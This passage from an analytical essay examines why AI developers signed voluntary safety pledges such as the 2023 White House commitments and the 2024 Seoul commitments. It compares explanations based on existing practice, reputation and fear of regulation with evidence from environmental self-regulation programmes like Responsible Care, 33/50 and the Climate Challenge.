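A sentence limiting the scope of the July text further reduced the extra work that signing required. Five of the eight promises, those on testing, weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports, applied only to models within scope. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that this meant the next generation of models. A company could therefore sign on 21 July without changing any product it already sold. Of the three promises that applied regardless of the model, only information sharing required a definite step.

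Fist noted that the wording apparently also left out narrower systems. Its exemption for models that trailed the leaders mattered a lot for Meta, which had just released the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, said that someone had posted a version without the safeguards within a day.

It was also unclear whether "current industry frontier" meant the best models of July 2023, which the text listed, or the best models at the time of each release. A company that trailed its rivals would eventually surpass the July 2023 models, but it might never surpass the best models at the time of its own releases. Under the second reading, its promises about models might therefore never apply to anything it released.

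The September wording removed this problem by comparing each new model with the signatory's own best, but other changes loosened the promises. The White House added that companies would test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company with an image generator could reasonably skip the tests for biological weapons. It also made information sharing subject to companies' existing contracts. The eight companies that signed in September therefore made promises that covered more of their models but left them more room to decide what each model needed.

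### Who already had a safety framework at Seoul

For the Seoul pledge, it is easier to tell which companies were already doing the main thing asked of them, because a safety framework is a public document with a date. Anthropic was the first company to try one, in September 2023, eight months before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one on 17 May 2024, four days before the signing. The other thirteen original signatories had not yet published theirs.

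The three frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written contained most of what the Seoul text required. METR compared them in August 2024 and found that each included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, plans to test whether a model was approaching them, safeguards, and conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards fell short. The companies could keep the central Seoul promise by maintaining these frameworks.

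Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft had made the White House promises but still had to write a framework. G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu had neither made those promises nor written a framework. All sixteen companies signed the same text on the same day, but these seven took on the most new obligations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that among companies with a framework, 98 per cent of the safety-minded and 96 per cent of the indifferent would sign. An outsider who gives such a company a 50 per cent chance of being safety-minded should raise that to only 50.5 per cent after it signs. Among companies without a framework, suppose that 80 per cent of the safety-minded but only 40 per cent of the indifferent would sign, because the rest don't want the work. A signature should then raise the estimate from 50 to 67 per cent. By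 this reasoning, outsiders learn more from xAI's decision to sign than from Anthropic's, even if Anthropic is the more careful company.

The gap between the two percentages depends on whether indifferent companies expected to have to do the work. If they thought they could sign and write nothing, they had no more reason to refuse than Anthropic did. According to METR, IBM, for example, later summarized its existing governance practices and did not publish a framework for severe risks.

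Google published its framework four days before the signing. The framework may have been ready by then anyway, or Google may have hurried to finish it for the summit. If Google hurried, comparing the pledge with the company's practice on signing day would wrongly suggest that the pledge added nothing, when the prospect of signing had led Google to produce the document. Similarly, states may have made their early cuts in CFCs because they knew a treaty was coming.

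### Whether the existing practice shows concern for safety

Someone who thinks signatures reveal concern for safety could accept this and reply that companies with good practices had adopted them out of such concern. Anthropic wrote a safety framework when no government had asked it to, and many of its competitors didn't. That is evidence of some concern for safety, and probably better evidence than signing a pledge that required nothing new.

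But in that case, the framework is the evidence of the company's concern about safety. An outsider who read Anthropic's framework in 2023 should have raised their estimate of that concern then. By May 2024, they would have expected Anthropic to sign at Seoul whether its concern was deep or shallow, because signing required little more of it either way. Counting the signature as further evidence would count the framework twice.

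A signature can still tell outsiders something about a practice they can't see. Journalists can't inspect how a company guards its model weights, so a promise to guard them might reveal that the company already does. This works only if companies with poor security are reluctant to make the same promise, and they have little reason to be when nobody can check. Signatures are therefore least reliable for the practices outsiders most need information about, unless companies can prove they kept their promises. Fist wanted companies to be able to prove they had met particular commitments, because in security there is a big difference between doing something on paper and doing it well enough.

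Companies can also adopt good practices for reasons other than safety. A company that cared only about money would still protect an asset that had cost it tens of millions of dollars. It would also test its products for faults that might embarrass it, and the White House text described red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". Practices that drive customers away are better evidence of concern for safety. If a developer had been watermarking its images before July 2023 at the risk of losing users to competitors, that would have revealed more about its priorities than good security did.

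### What a promise to continue adds

A company that promises to continue what it is already doing gives up the freedom to stop. Testing that seems worthwhile in 2023 may seem much less so when a competitor is about to release a better model. The White House commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and a company's circumstances might change a great deal before then. A company that expected to cut its testing had a reason not to sign. Signing could therefore show that a company expected its good practices to last, which outsiders can't learn from the practices themselves.

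The value of this information depends on what happens to a company that later stops doing what it promised. Suppose a developer sees a 30 per cent chance that it will one day be able to gain $10 million by skipping its tests. If breaking its promise would cost it nothing, it can sign and still skip them, so signing costs it nothing. If exposure would do $4 million of damage, it would still skip the tests and accept the damage, so the expected cost of signing is 30 per cent of $4 million, or $1.2 million. If exposure would do $15 million of damage, it would run the tests and forgo the $10 million, so the expected cost is 30 per cent of $10 million, or $3 million. The promise changes what the company does only in this last case.

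This matches what Downs and colleagues found for tariffs, where a penalty sustains a treaty only if the violator loses at least as much from it as it would gain by cheating. The White House and Seoul pledges had no formal penalty, so the promise to continue probably constrained companies that feared public criticism or staff protests, but only weakly. Outsiders can learn most from the promise when a company keeps a practice after it has become expensive, which they can't observe on the day of signing.

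### What to expect if this view is right

If companies sign because they already comply, they should be more likely to sign a pledge the closer it is to their existing practice. Nearly every company should sign a pledge that describes common practice. The companies that refuse should be those whose practices conflict with the text, and a company offered a pledge in parts should accept the parts it already follows. A careful company with unusual methods might refuse, while a less careful one whose practices happened to fit the text would sign. If signing instead reveals concern for safety, the careful company should sign and the less careful one should refuse, at least when the careful company thinks the pledge would make its models safer.

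If this view is right, signing should also change very little. Signatories should do best on promises that match what they already did and worst on those that required new work, and their conduct should follow the same trend after signing as before. During drafting, we should see each company try to bring the text closer to its existing practices.

If this view is right, a weaker threat of regulation would have little effect on practices that companies adopted for their own reasons. Companies would drop a practice when those reasons disappeared, for example when testing started to delay a valuable product, and they would do so about as often whether or not they had promised to continue it.

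## The view that companies signed for their reputation

A company can gain from signing a pledge even if it places no value on safety and has no good practices to confirm. Governments published unranked lists of the White House and Seoul signatories, so a careless developer appeared beside its most respected competitors. If customers, recruits, investors or officials take a place on such a list as a sign of responsibility, then R, the benefit to reputation, may exceed C, the added cost, even without the other terms in the decision rule.

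### Credit that every signatory shares

Wang and colleagues found large differences between the White House signatories, but someone who knew only that a company had signed would have thought equally well of all sixteen. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen" in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, their 2000 study of American chemical companies. Without a common standard, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can use the differences to decide which companies to press harder. Those differences are harder to see once all the companies adopt the same standard.

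Suppose outsiders who know only whether a company signed rate signatories at 60 out of 100 for safety and all others at 40. A careful company that could earn an 85 by opening its records gains nothing from signing, because it can get the 85 either way. A careless company whose records would earn it a 25 keeps them closed and signs to get the 60. If there is a 10 per cent chance that outsiders will learn its true record anyway, signing raises its expected rating by 90 per cent of the 20-point difference, or 18 points. If the chance is 80 per cent, signing adds only 4 points. Signing therefore improves a careless company's reputation most when outsiders are least able to check its record. If outsiders can't check any records, the careful company also gains from signing, since it has no way to prove that it deserves the 85.

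Membership can also protect a company after an accident, because the company can point to it as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. King and Lenox expected companies with poor records to value this protection more, because campaigners, courts and regulators are more likely to pursue them.

Careful companies have their own reason to join, because outsiders may blame a whole industry for one company's accident. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls later showed that Americans did not distinguish between individual chemical companies and the industry unless they lived within a few miles of a chemical plant. The industry's bad reputation does the most harm to large companies that sell little except chemicals, and less to diversified ones such as General Electric. By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic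 should worry more than Apple about a general loss of trust in AI, and should be keener to have less careful competitors sign and improve.

Concern for reputation can lead to real safety work, but it doesn't have to. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, so they can protect themselves only by fishing less. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging the industry's reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can try to improve that reputation without reducing the pollution.

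### What the credit is worth

The likely audiences for a pledge want different things from it. A business that buys an AI system wants to know that the system will not cause a scandal, and an investor wants to avoid lawsuits. A researcher choosing between employers may prefer a responsible one, and an official wants a company that will cooperate. The chemical industry thought its public standing mattered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, and its trade association listed better public perception as one of two purposes of its safety programme. According to King and Lenox, some managers of socially responsible funds rewarded companies for adopting such standards.

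A researcher would have to measure the effect directly to show that an AI pledge influenced any of these people. They could compare the share prices of signatories with those of similar companies around 21 July 2023. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had no publicly traded shares, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have so many other businesses that a small effect would be hard to find. A survey might work better. Researchers could tell a random half of the business customers surveyed that a supplier had signed, then compare how willing the two halves were to buy.

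Without a measurement of this kind, R is a guess. This is a weakness of the reputation view, because its supporters can explain any signature by assuming that R was large enough. Not everyone gave the companies credit, either. EPIC, for example, quickly criticized the White House commitments. If well-informed critics discount a pledge, most of the reputational benefit must come from people who pay less attention.

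### What happened in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, is a well-measured example of companies sharing a reputation without outside checks on their work. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities without specifying results. For instance, a company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company chose its own targets, much as each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds, and assessed its own progress once a year. The association never expelled a member for failing to comply.

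King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected that year from a facility of its size and line of business. A facility that emitted more than expected counted as dirty even if it belonged to a clean part of the industry.

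Dirtier firms joined more often, as the smoke-screen argument predicts. Larger firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and firms whose names or brands a sample of business students recognized also joined more often. All of these had more to lose from the industry's bad name. However, members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

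Members then reduced their emissions, relative to similar facilities, more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, so it may have missed a real effect. The study therefore gives no sign that joining made firms cleaner, and its evidence that joining made them dirtier is inconclusive. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto the firms that stayed out.

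Members and non-members differed before the programme began, and this selection effect could have biased the comparison in either direction. Firms that found pollution hard to cut may have joined for the publicity or the advice. Others may have joined because they were about to cut pollution anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for influences that push a firm to join without directly affecting the plant under study. In their example, local pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey gives Dow more reason to join. Dow's Louisiana plant then enters the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If its pollution afterwards differs from that of similar plants outside the programme, membership is a plausible cause.

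Their early working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership had no significant average effect on pollution per employee. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to a comparable plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so a rise of that size would cancel more than three years of progress.

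The difference between the two versions is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure. The method also assumes that a cleaner process at one of a firm's plants does not make it much cheaper to clean up the others, which may not always be true. Still, neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average. If pollution rose, a likely explanation is that membership relieved firms of outside pressure, and some used it as a substitute for cleaning up.

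In the working paper, the programme had its most harmful effect on plants that had been relatively clean, while dirtier plants did somewhat better. This fits badly with the idea that the worst companies abuse a pledge most. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that other members may have pressured the dirtier plants or shown them what to do. If the same holds for AI, a careless company might learn something from signing, while a company with a good reputation might relax.

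In 2002 the trade association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, preliminary draft) describes the new system, which started in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. To pass, a company had to have a management system for safety and the environment and show progress, but it did not have to reduce its pollution below a particular level.

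In the version published under the same title, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after certification and inside and outside the programme. They found no statistically significant average effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant average effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

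These results suggest that audits alone may not make a pledge work, but they are not conclusive. The association had modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic studies of that standard found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than others. Their draft also contained signs of a benefit from Responsible Care audits in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed longer to take effect.

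### How far the comparison with AI holds

Economists could study Responsible Care because the government collected pollution figures for each plant every year. AI safety practice has no equivalent measure. A researcher cannot look up how thoroughly each developer tested its models in a given year, or how many employees could have copied its model weights. King and Lenox studied one of the best-measured industries in America, and they thought an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many others.

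The small number of advanced AI companies is a further problem. The two studies of Responsible Care's early years each covered about 1,500 firms or more, most of them outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly every firm in a concentrated industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers struggle to identify its effects because few non-members remain for comparison. Advanced AI is such an industry. Even with perfect data on the sixteen White House signatories, researchers could not tell what those companies would have done had they not signed.

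The estimate of 15.9 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much a pledge changes an AI developer's conduct. The argument about shared credit applies better to AI, and poor measurement strengthens it, because a pledge can hide poor conduct only if outsiders cannot see that conduct. However, there are only a few leading AI developers, and journalists probably watch each of them more closely than they watched the average chemical firm. A careless AI company may find it harder to hide its practices from a reporter with a source inside the company than from a statistician.

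### When a reputation is worth protecting

Wanting a good reputation can also make a company keep its promises. Critics can quote a promise, so conduct that would attract little notice at a company that had promised nothing becomes a news story at one that signed. In the invented example, outsiders who learn of a careless company's record rate it at 25 whether or not it signed. Suppose instead that they punish a signatory for hypocrisy and rate it at 5. Signing in bad faith then raises the company's rating by 20 points if nobody finds out and lowers it by 20 if somebody does, so on average it hurts the company if the chance of discovery is above one half. A company that signed only for the credit would then have a reason to do the work it promised, and its motive for signing would matter much less.

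The chemical industry's trade association relied on this mechanism. It considered reputation and shaming its most effective way of pressuring members, and it held thousands of meetings a year at which firms could exchange information. As far as King and Lenox could tell, this was not enough. They contrasted the association with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another scholar had judged highly successful. The institute had the backing of a regulator. It twice passed its assessments of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to administer penalties.

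AI pledges have mostly lacked such outsiders. In September 2026 technology leaders signed another voluntary agreement at the White House. Asked whether it was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Laws against deceptive statements could give public promises more force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies for misleading consumers, which can lead to civil penalties. ABC News reported that the agency had opened a broad inquiry into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials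 and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day under their own consumer protection laws. They allege that it misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) explains that the states want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that in November California's attorney general also sued the company, alleging deceptive safety claims.

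These cases show that a company can get into legal trouble over what it says about safety, but not that anyone has enforced a voluntary pledge in this way. Curi does not mention a pledge among the subjects of the FTC's demands, although a request for marketing materials might cover advertising that promotes one. The eight states' main reported allegations concern what OpenAI told users about ChatGPT. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The states still have to prove their claims.

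A broken pledge would probably be harder to punish than a false advertisement. If a company advertises that outside experts tested its model, a court can check whether they did. A promise to prioritize research on societal risks gives a court very little to check, and most customers have never read it. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by a certain date is precise enough to check, but it is not obvious which consumers a late document would have misled. The threat of lawsuits may also weaken pledges, because it gives companies a reason to ask for vaguer ones or stop making them.

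### What reputation-seeking companies would do

If companies sign for their reputation, those with poor safety records should be at least as willing to sign as those with good ones, provided that the pledge is hard to check. If signing reveals concern for safety, those with poor records should be less willing. If reputation is the motive, we should also expect companies to sign more readily when a president or prime minister announces their names than when an obscure body offers the same text, and well-known companies to be the most eager. During drafting, we should expect companies to prefer promises that sound impressive but commit them to little.

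If companies sign for their reputation, they should refuse pledges that are disliked by the people whose opinion they value, or that would expose them to penalties outweighing the credit for signing. They should also lose interest as public attention fades. For example, a company might publish a safety framework in time for a summit, when reporters are counting which companies have one, and then neglect to update it.

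This view's most useful prediction is that companies will put more effort into promises outsiders can see them keep, such as publishing frameworks, reporting on new models and marking AI-generated images, than into internal testing and protecting model weights, where few people would notice a failure. If companies instead signed because they already complied, they should do best on whatever they were doing before signing, whether or not outsiders can see it.

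A fair test of the reputation view has to compare promises that cost about the same, because promises that outsiders can see may also be easier to keep. Publishing a document, for example, is cheaper than securing a data centre. The test also has to allow for companies' commercial reasons to protect their model weights. The best evidence for the view would be a company that does expensive new work that outsiders can check, such as watermarking, while neglecting cheaper work that they cannot see.

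## The view that companies signed because they expected or feared regulation

A government that invites a company to sign a safety pledge can often regulate the company too. The legal benefit of signing, L in the decision rule, may therefore be larger than the terms of the pledge suggest, because it can include avoiding new laws and inspections. A company might sign for this reason even if it cared about neither safety nor its public reputation.

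This explanation covers three motives that are easily confused. In regulatory anticipation, a company thinks a law is coming and may sign to prepare for it or to show legislators which rules would be workable. In pre-emption of law, a company thinks legislators could still drop or weaken the law and may sign to persuade them that they don't need it. Finally, a company that already answers to a regulator may sign in the hope of fewer inspections and milder penalties. Companies with different motives can therefore sign the same pledge, then behave differently afterwards.

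### How a threat can make signing worthwhile

Economists have studied these motives mainly in pollution control. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a regulator and a polluter that can agree on voluntary cuts while legislation remains possible. With a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off. The company generally agrees to larger cuts when legislation is more likely.

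Suppose a law would cost a developer $50 million and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so its expected cost is $20 million. Signing a pledge would cost the developer $5 million and reduce the law's chance of passing to 25 per cent, which would lower the law's expected cost to $12.5 million. Adding the cost of the pledge gives $17.5 million, so the developer can expect to save $2.5 million by signing. If the pledge had instead reduced the chance from 80 to 50 per cent, the developer would have been willing to pay up to $15 million for it.

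The example assumes that the developer's own signature causes the whole reduction in the chance of a law. But a law usually applies to an entire industry, so companies that refuse to sign also benefit if it fails. If the other developers sign anyway, one more signature might reduce the chance of the law by only one percentage point. That would be worth $0.5 million to the developer, far less than the $5 million it would pay. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely when there are several companies. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies in an industry still have a reason to take part even though others free-ride.

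Nearly all large AI developers signed, but if the pledges had been demanding, this theory would predict fewer signatures. One explanation is that the pledges required little of the companies. Another is that a prominent refusal might have convinced legislators that the pledges had failed, in which case each signature reduced the chance of regulation by much more than one percentage point.

### How a pledge can forestall a law

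Some industries have been open about wanting to avoid regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain how voluntary action can achieve this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. People who want a stricter law have to inform themselves, organize and lobby, which takes money and effort. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by improving their conduct just enough that a stricter law is no longer worth campaigning for.

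In a 1998 working version, Maxwell and colleagues model this as a three-stage game. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of organizing, and if they do, both sides lobby over the law. Companies then produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. Pre-emption works only when the cost of organizing is neither very high nor very low. If it is very high, companies have no campaign to fear and so no reason to cut pollution. If it is very low, preventing a campaign would take such large cuts that companies would rather face one.

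The model fits some American data. Releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although the law did not yet regulate them. States where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after Maxwell and colleagues allowed for the possibility that pollution had led people to join. But membership is only a rough measure of the threat of regulation. Companies in those states may also have feared bad publicity.

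The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary cuts are binding, as when a company has built a cleaner process into its factory. A company that signed the White House pledge could stop testing its models at any time, so legislators had less reason to accept the pledge in place of a law.

Legislators and voters may be less demanding. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If people react to AI pledges in the same way, a pledge that required little but was signed by every developer could be quite effective at forestalling a law, which would give developers a reason to want their competitors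 to sign.

### Gentler treatment in the 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary programme called 33/50 in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. By 1995 the agency had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had joined. Those that joined had to file a plan to reduce their emissions, but nobody could enforce the targets.

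The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get no relief for joining and no extra scrutiny for staying out. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested this claim on 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities between 1989 and 1995. They controlled for factors including each facility's pollution and past violations. They estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections by 26 or 37 per cent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. The estimated effect on enforcement actions in 1993 and 1994 was smaller and not statistically significant.

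Companies also seem to have anticipated this treatment, since those with the most to gain from a friendlier regulator were the most likely to join. Of the companies that joined, 42 per cent had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10 per cent of those that did not. The companies that joined were also much larger, but when Innes and Sam controlled for size and other differences, a recent enforcement action still raised the chance of joining by 12 percentage points.

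Innes and Sam also tested rival explanations. Companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join, which counts against the idea that companies joined to attract customers. Few customers would have known who had joined, since even a researcher had to make an effort to find out. The participants had not already made most of their cuts either, having reduced their releases by 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 per cent for non-participants. There was some evidence of pre-emption, since companies in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join.

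None of this proves that inspectors deliberately rewarded companies for joining. Inspectors may have thought participants were managing their pollution better and focused on other companies instead. Either way, a company that expected fewer inspections had a reason to join.

For AI companies, this motive depends on a regulator having some discretion over how it treats each company. Of the three main pledges, only the European Code has such a regulator. Companies that signed the other two could hope for little more than goodwill from officials who might later regulate them.

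### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

In 1994, the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry agreed on the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. To encourage companies to join, the department suggested that successful voluntary action "may negate the need for legislation or regulation", and that companies might be able to count their cuts towards future legal requirements. The programme therefore appealed both to companies that hoped to prevent a law and to those that expected one. Companies set their own targets, faced no penalty for missing them and could leave at any time.

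Delmas and Montes-Sancho's *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* covers 133 electricity companies that produced three quarters of the sector's carbon dioxide. Of these, 61 joined the voluntary programme at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 51 never joined. The early joiners spent more on dealing with regulators, and their states' members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws. They were also more likely to belong to the industry's trade association, which had helped to create the programme, and they already spent a larger share of their budgets on environmental protection. The late joiners had been spending less on environmental protection than the companies that never joined.

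Delmas and Montes-Sancho then compared how much carbon dioxide the companies emitted per unit of electricity up to 2000. Participants as a whole did not improve significantly more than non-participants, but the early joiners did. According to the model, an early joiner that emitted the industry average of 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour in 1995 would emit 0.418 tons in 2000, a fall of about 7.5 per cent of the starting level each year.

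A likely explanation is that late joiners wanted the benefits without the work. By October 1996 the department had announced that participants' promises amounted to nearly half the cuts the United States had pledged internationally, so a late joiner could assume that the programme would succeed without its help. Staying out had also become embarrassing. A campaign group had listed the utility Virginia Power among the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. If this explanation is right, late joiners may have signed mainly for their reputation, while early joiners were responding to political pressure. The study included too few late joiners to settle this, only 21, and it did not test whether the programme prevented any laws.

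For AI, these findings are a reason to treat the seven companies that signed at the White House in July 2023 separately from those that joined later. The two groups may have faced different pressures and had different plans for keeping their promises.

### What the companies' own words reveal

The best textual evidence for this view is that the White House signatories said they intended to keep their commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. They at least publicly acknowledged that such regulation was possible.

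However, the statement does not reveal which motive the companies had. A company preparing for a law would naturally describe its pledge as temporary, but one hoping to prevent a law could agree to the same words, since a pledge that stands in for a law gives legislators a reason to wait. The officials who drew up the terms may also have shaped the wording as much as the companies did.

A more basic objection is that governments may turn to pledges when they cannot pass a law. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) models government-sponsored agreements as weak tools for cases in which political opposition rules out a tax. His 2003 article in the magazine *Regulation* gives the example of the Clinton administration, which proposed an energy tax in early 1993, gave it up by June in the face of opposition, and later that year published a climate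 plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. On this account, an invitation to sign indicates that the threat of regulation is weak, and companies that accept may have little fear of it.

The Climate Challenge began just after that plan, yet Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe an industry that was worried about new rules. Both accounts could be right, because some companies still faced pressure in their own states after a tax had failed in Washington, and those companies tended to join first. AI developers also operate under several governments at once, so they may have feared regulation elsewhere even if the threat from Congress was weak.

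Even a weak threat of regulation could explain why a company signed a pledge, if signing cost little enough. A company facing a law that would cost it $50 million would gain by spending $0.3 million on a pledge that made the law just one percentage point less likely. The less a pledge requires, the less a signature reveals about how much regulation the company expected.

### Whether a pledge can do the work of a law

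Some companies may sincerely believe that voluntary promises would work better than legislation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when this could be true. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but a developer that skips them is more likely to suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

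If a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, developers would do better as a group by all being careful, but competition pushes them to cut corners. Below 33 per cent, the group gains more from speed than it loses to disasters, so punishing every careless developer would leave the group worse off. Above 78 per cent, developers choose to be careful without any rules.

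Han and colleagues then let the developers make a binding agreement before they race. A developer that promises to be careful and cheats can be slowed down by its partner or by an outside institution. One that openly refuses to promise faces no punishment. They simulate 100 developers, which tend to copy the most successful strategies. When punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher, developers that keep their promises and punish cheats become common in much of the middle range. When it is less effective, some developers keep making promises and breaking them.

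The model does not show how real companies behave, and it leaves out the harm a disaster would do to anyone but the developers. That omission matters a great deal for severe risks, because it makes carelessness look better for society than it may be. Still, the result suggests a way to test companies' motives. A company that wants a pledge to replace a law should want penalties for breaking it, because cheats may otherwise undermine it, while a company that only wants to delay the law would prefer a pledge without penalties. The White House and Seoul pledges have no formal penalties, so they resemble the model's weaker version at best.

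### Whether the motive is cynical

A company that hires testers because it expects a law to require them may have models just as safe as those of a company that hires them out of concern. Signing for these reasons can still seem cynical. The president of Friends of the Earth, whom Maxwell and colleagues quote, complained that companies had designed some environmental improvements "to preempt more stringent public policies".

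Companies in the 33/50 programme seem to have made real cuts in their releases, even though many probably hoped for gentler treatment. Innes and Sam estimated that joining reduced releases by more than 45 per cent of the 1990 level, mostly in the first year. But an earlier study put the reduction below 19 per cent, and another found no effect after accounting for changes over time. In the Climate Challenge, the companies under the most political pressure were the ones that cut their emissions. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* reports that the threat of regulation significantly reduced emissions while voluntary commitments had little effect, which suggests that the threat may matter more than the pledge.

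Pre-emption is harder to defend than preparation, because it can leave the public with less protection than the law would have provided. Maxwell and colleagues argue that it can still benefit both companies and consumers, since neither has to pay for a political fight and consumers can still campaign for regulation if the voluntary pollution cuts are too small. This depends on consumers being able to judge what the companies have done, which is difficult for AI safety, so a pledge might satisfy them without protecting them much.

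Even useful preparation may not last, since a company that does safety work only because it expects a law has no reason to continue once the law seems unlikely.

### What companies would do once a bill appears

As a bill becomes more likely to pass, companies gain more from preparing for it and less from trying to prevent it. Suppose a company can spend $5 million on safety work now, or wait and spend $6 million doing the same work in a hurry only if the law passes. Starting early saves money on average only if the law has more than about an 83 per cent chance of passing. A company that signed to prepare should therefore speed up its work as the vote approaches. One that signed to prevent the law should argue that its pledge makes the bill unnecessary, and should lose interest in the pledge if the bill passes.

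Companies sometimes go further and support strict rules. Lyon describes in Regulation how DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, volunteered in 1988 to stop making them by 1999. DuPont's pledge helped governments see a phase-out as feasible, and in 1990 they agreed to complete one by 2000. The company gained more than anyone because it was well ahead in developing substitutes. The aluminium company Alcoa, which had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 per cent from their 1990 level, supported a mandatory climate law and wanted it to give credit for past cuts. An AI developer that supports a strict bill may likewise hope to impose costs on its rivals.

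Support for a weak bill is even harder to interpret, because a company may be trying to prevent a stronger one. Its response to a bill that goes well beyond its pledge, when no weaker bill is available, would be more revealing. A company that signed to get gentler treatment might care less about whether such a bill passes than about who would enforce it and whether signatories would get credit.

| | Preparing for a law | Preventing or weakening a law | Earning gentler treatment |
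|---|---|---|---|
| **Most likely to sign** | Companies that expect the law to cover them | Companies that would lose most from the law | Companies already under a regulator's scrutiny |
| **Preferred pledge** | Close to the expected law | Cheap, but impressive to legislators | One that the regulator will reward |
| **When a strict bill appears** | Seek workable rules and credit for early work | Oppose it and point to the pledge | Seek favourable enforcement for signatories |
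| **When the bill is sure to pass** | Speed up the promised work | Neglect promises that go beyond the law | Keep promises that the regulator values |
| **When the threat of a law fades** | Slow down work done only for the law | Do just enough to keep the threat from returning | Carry on while the regulator still has discretion |

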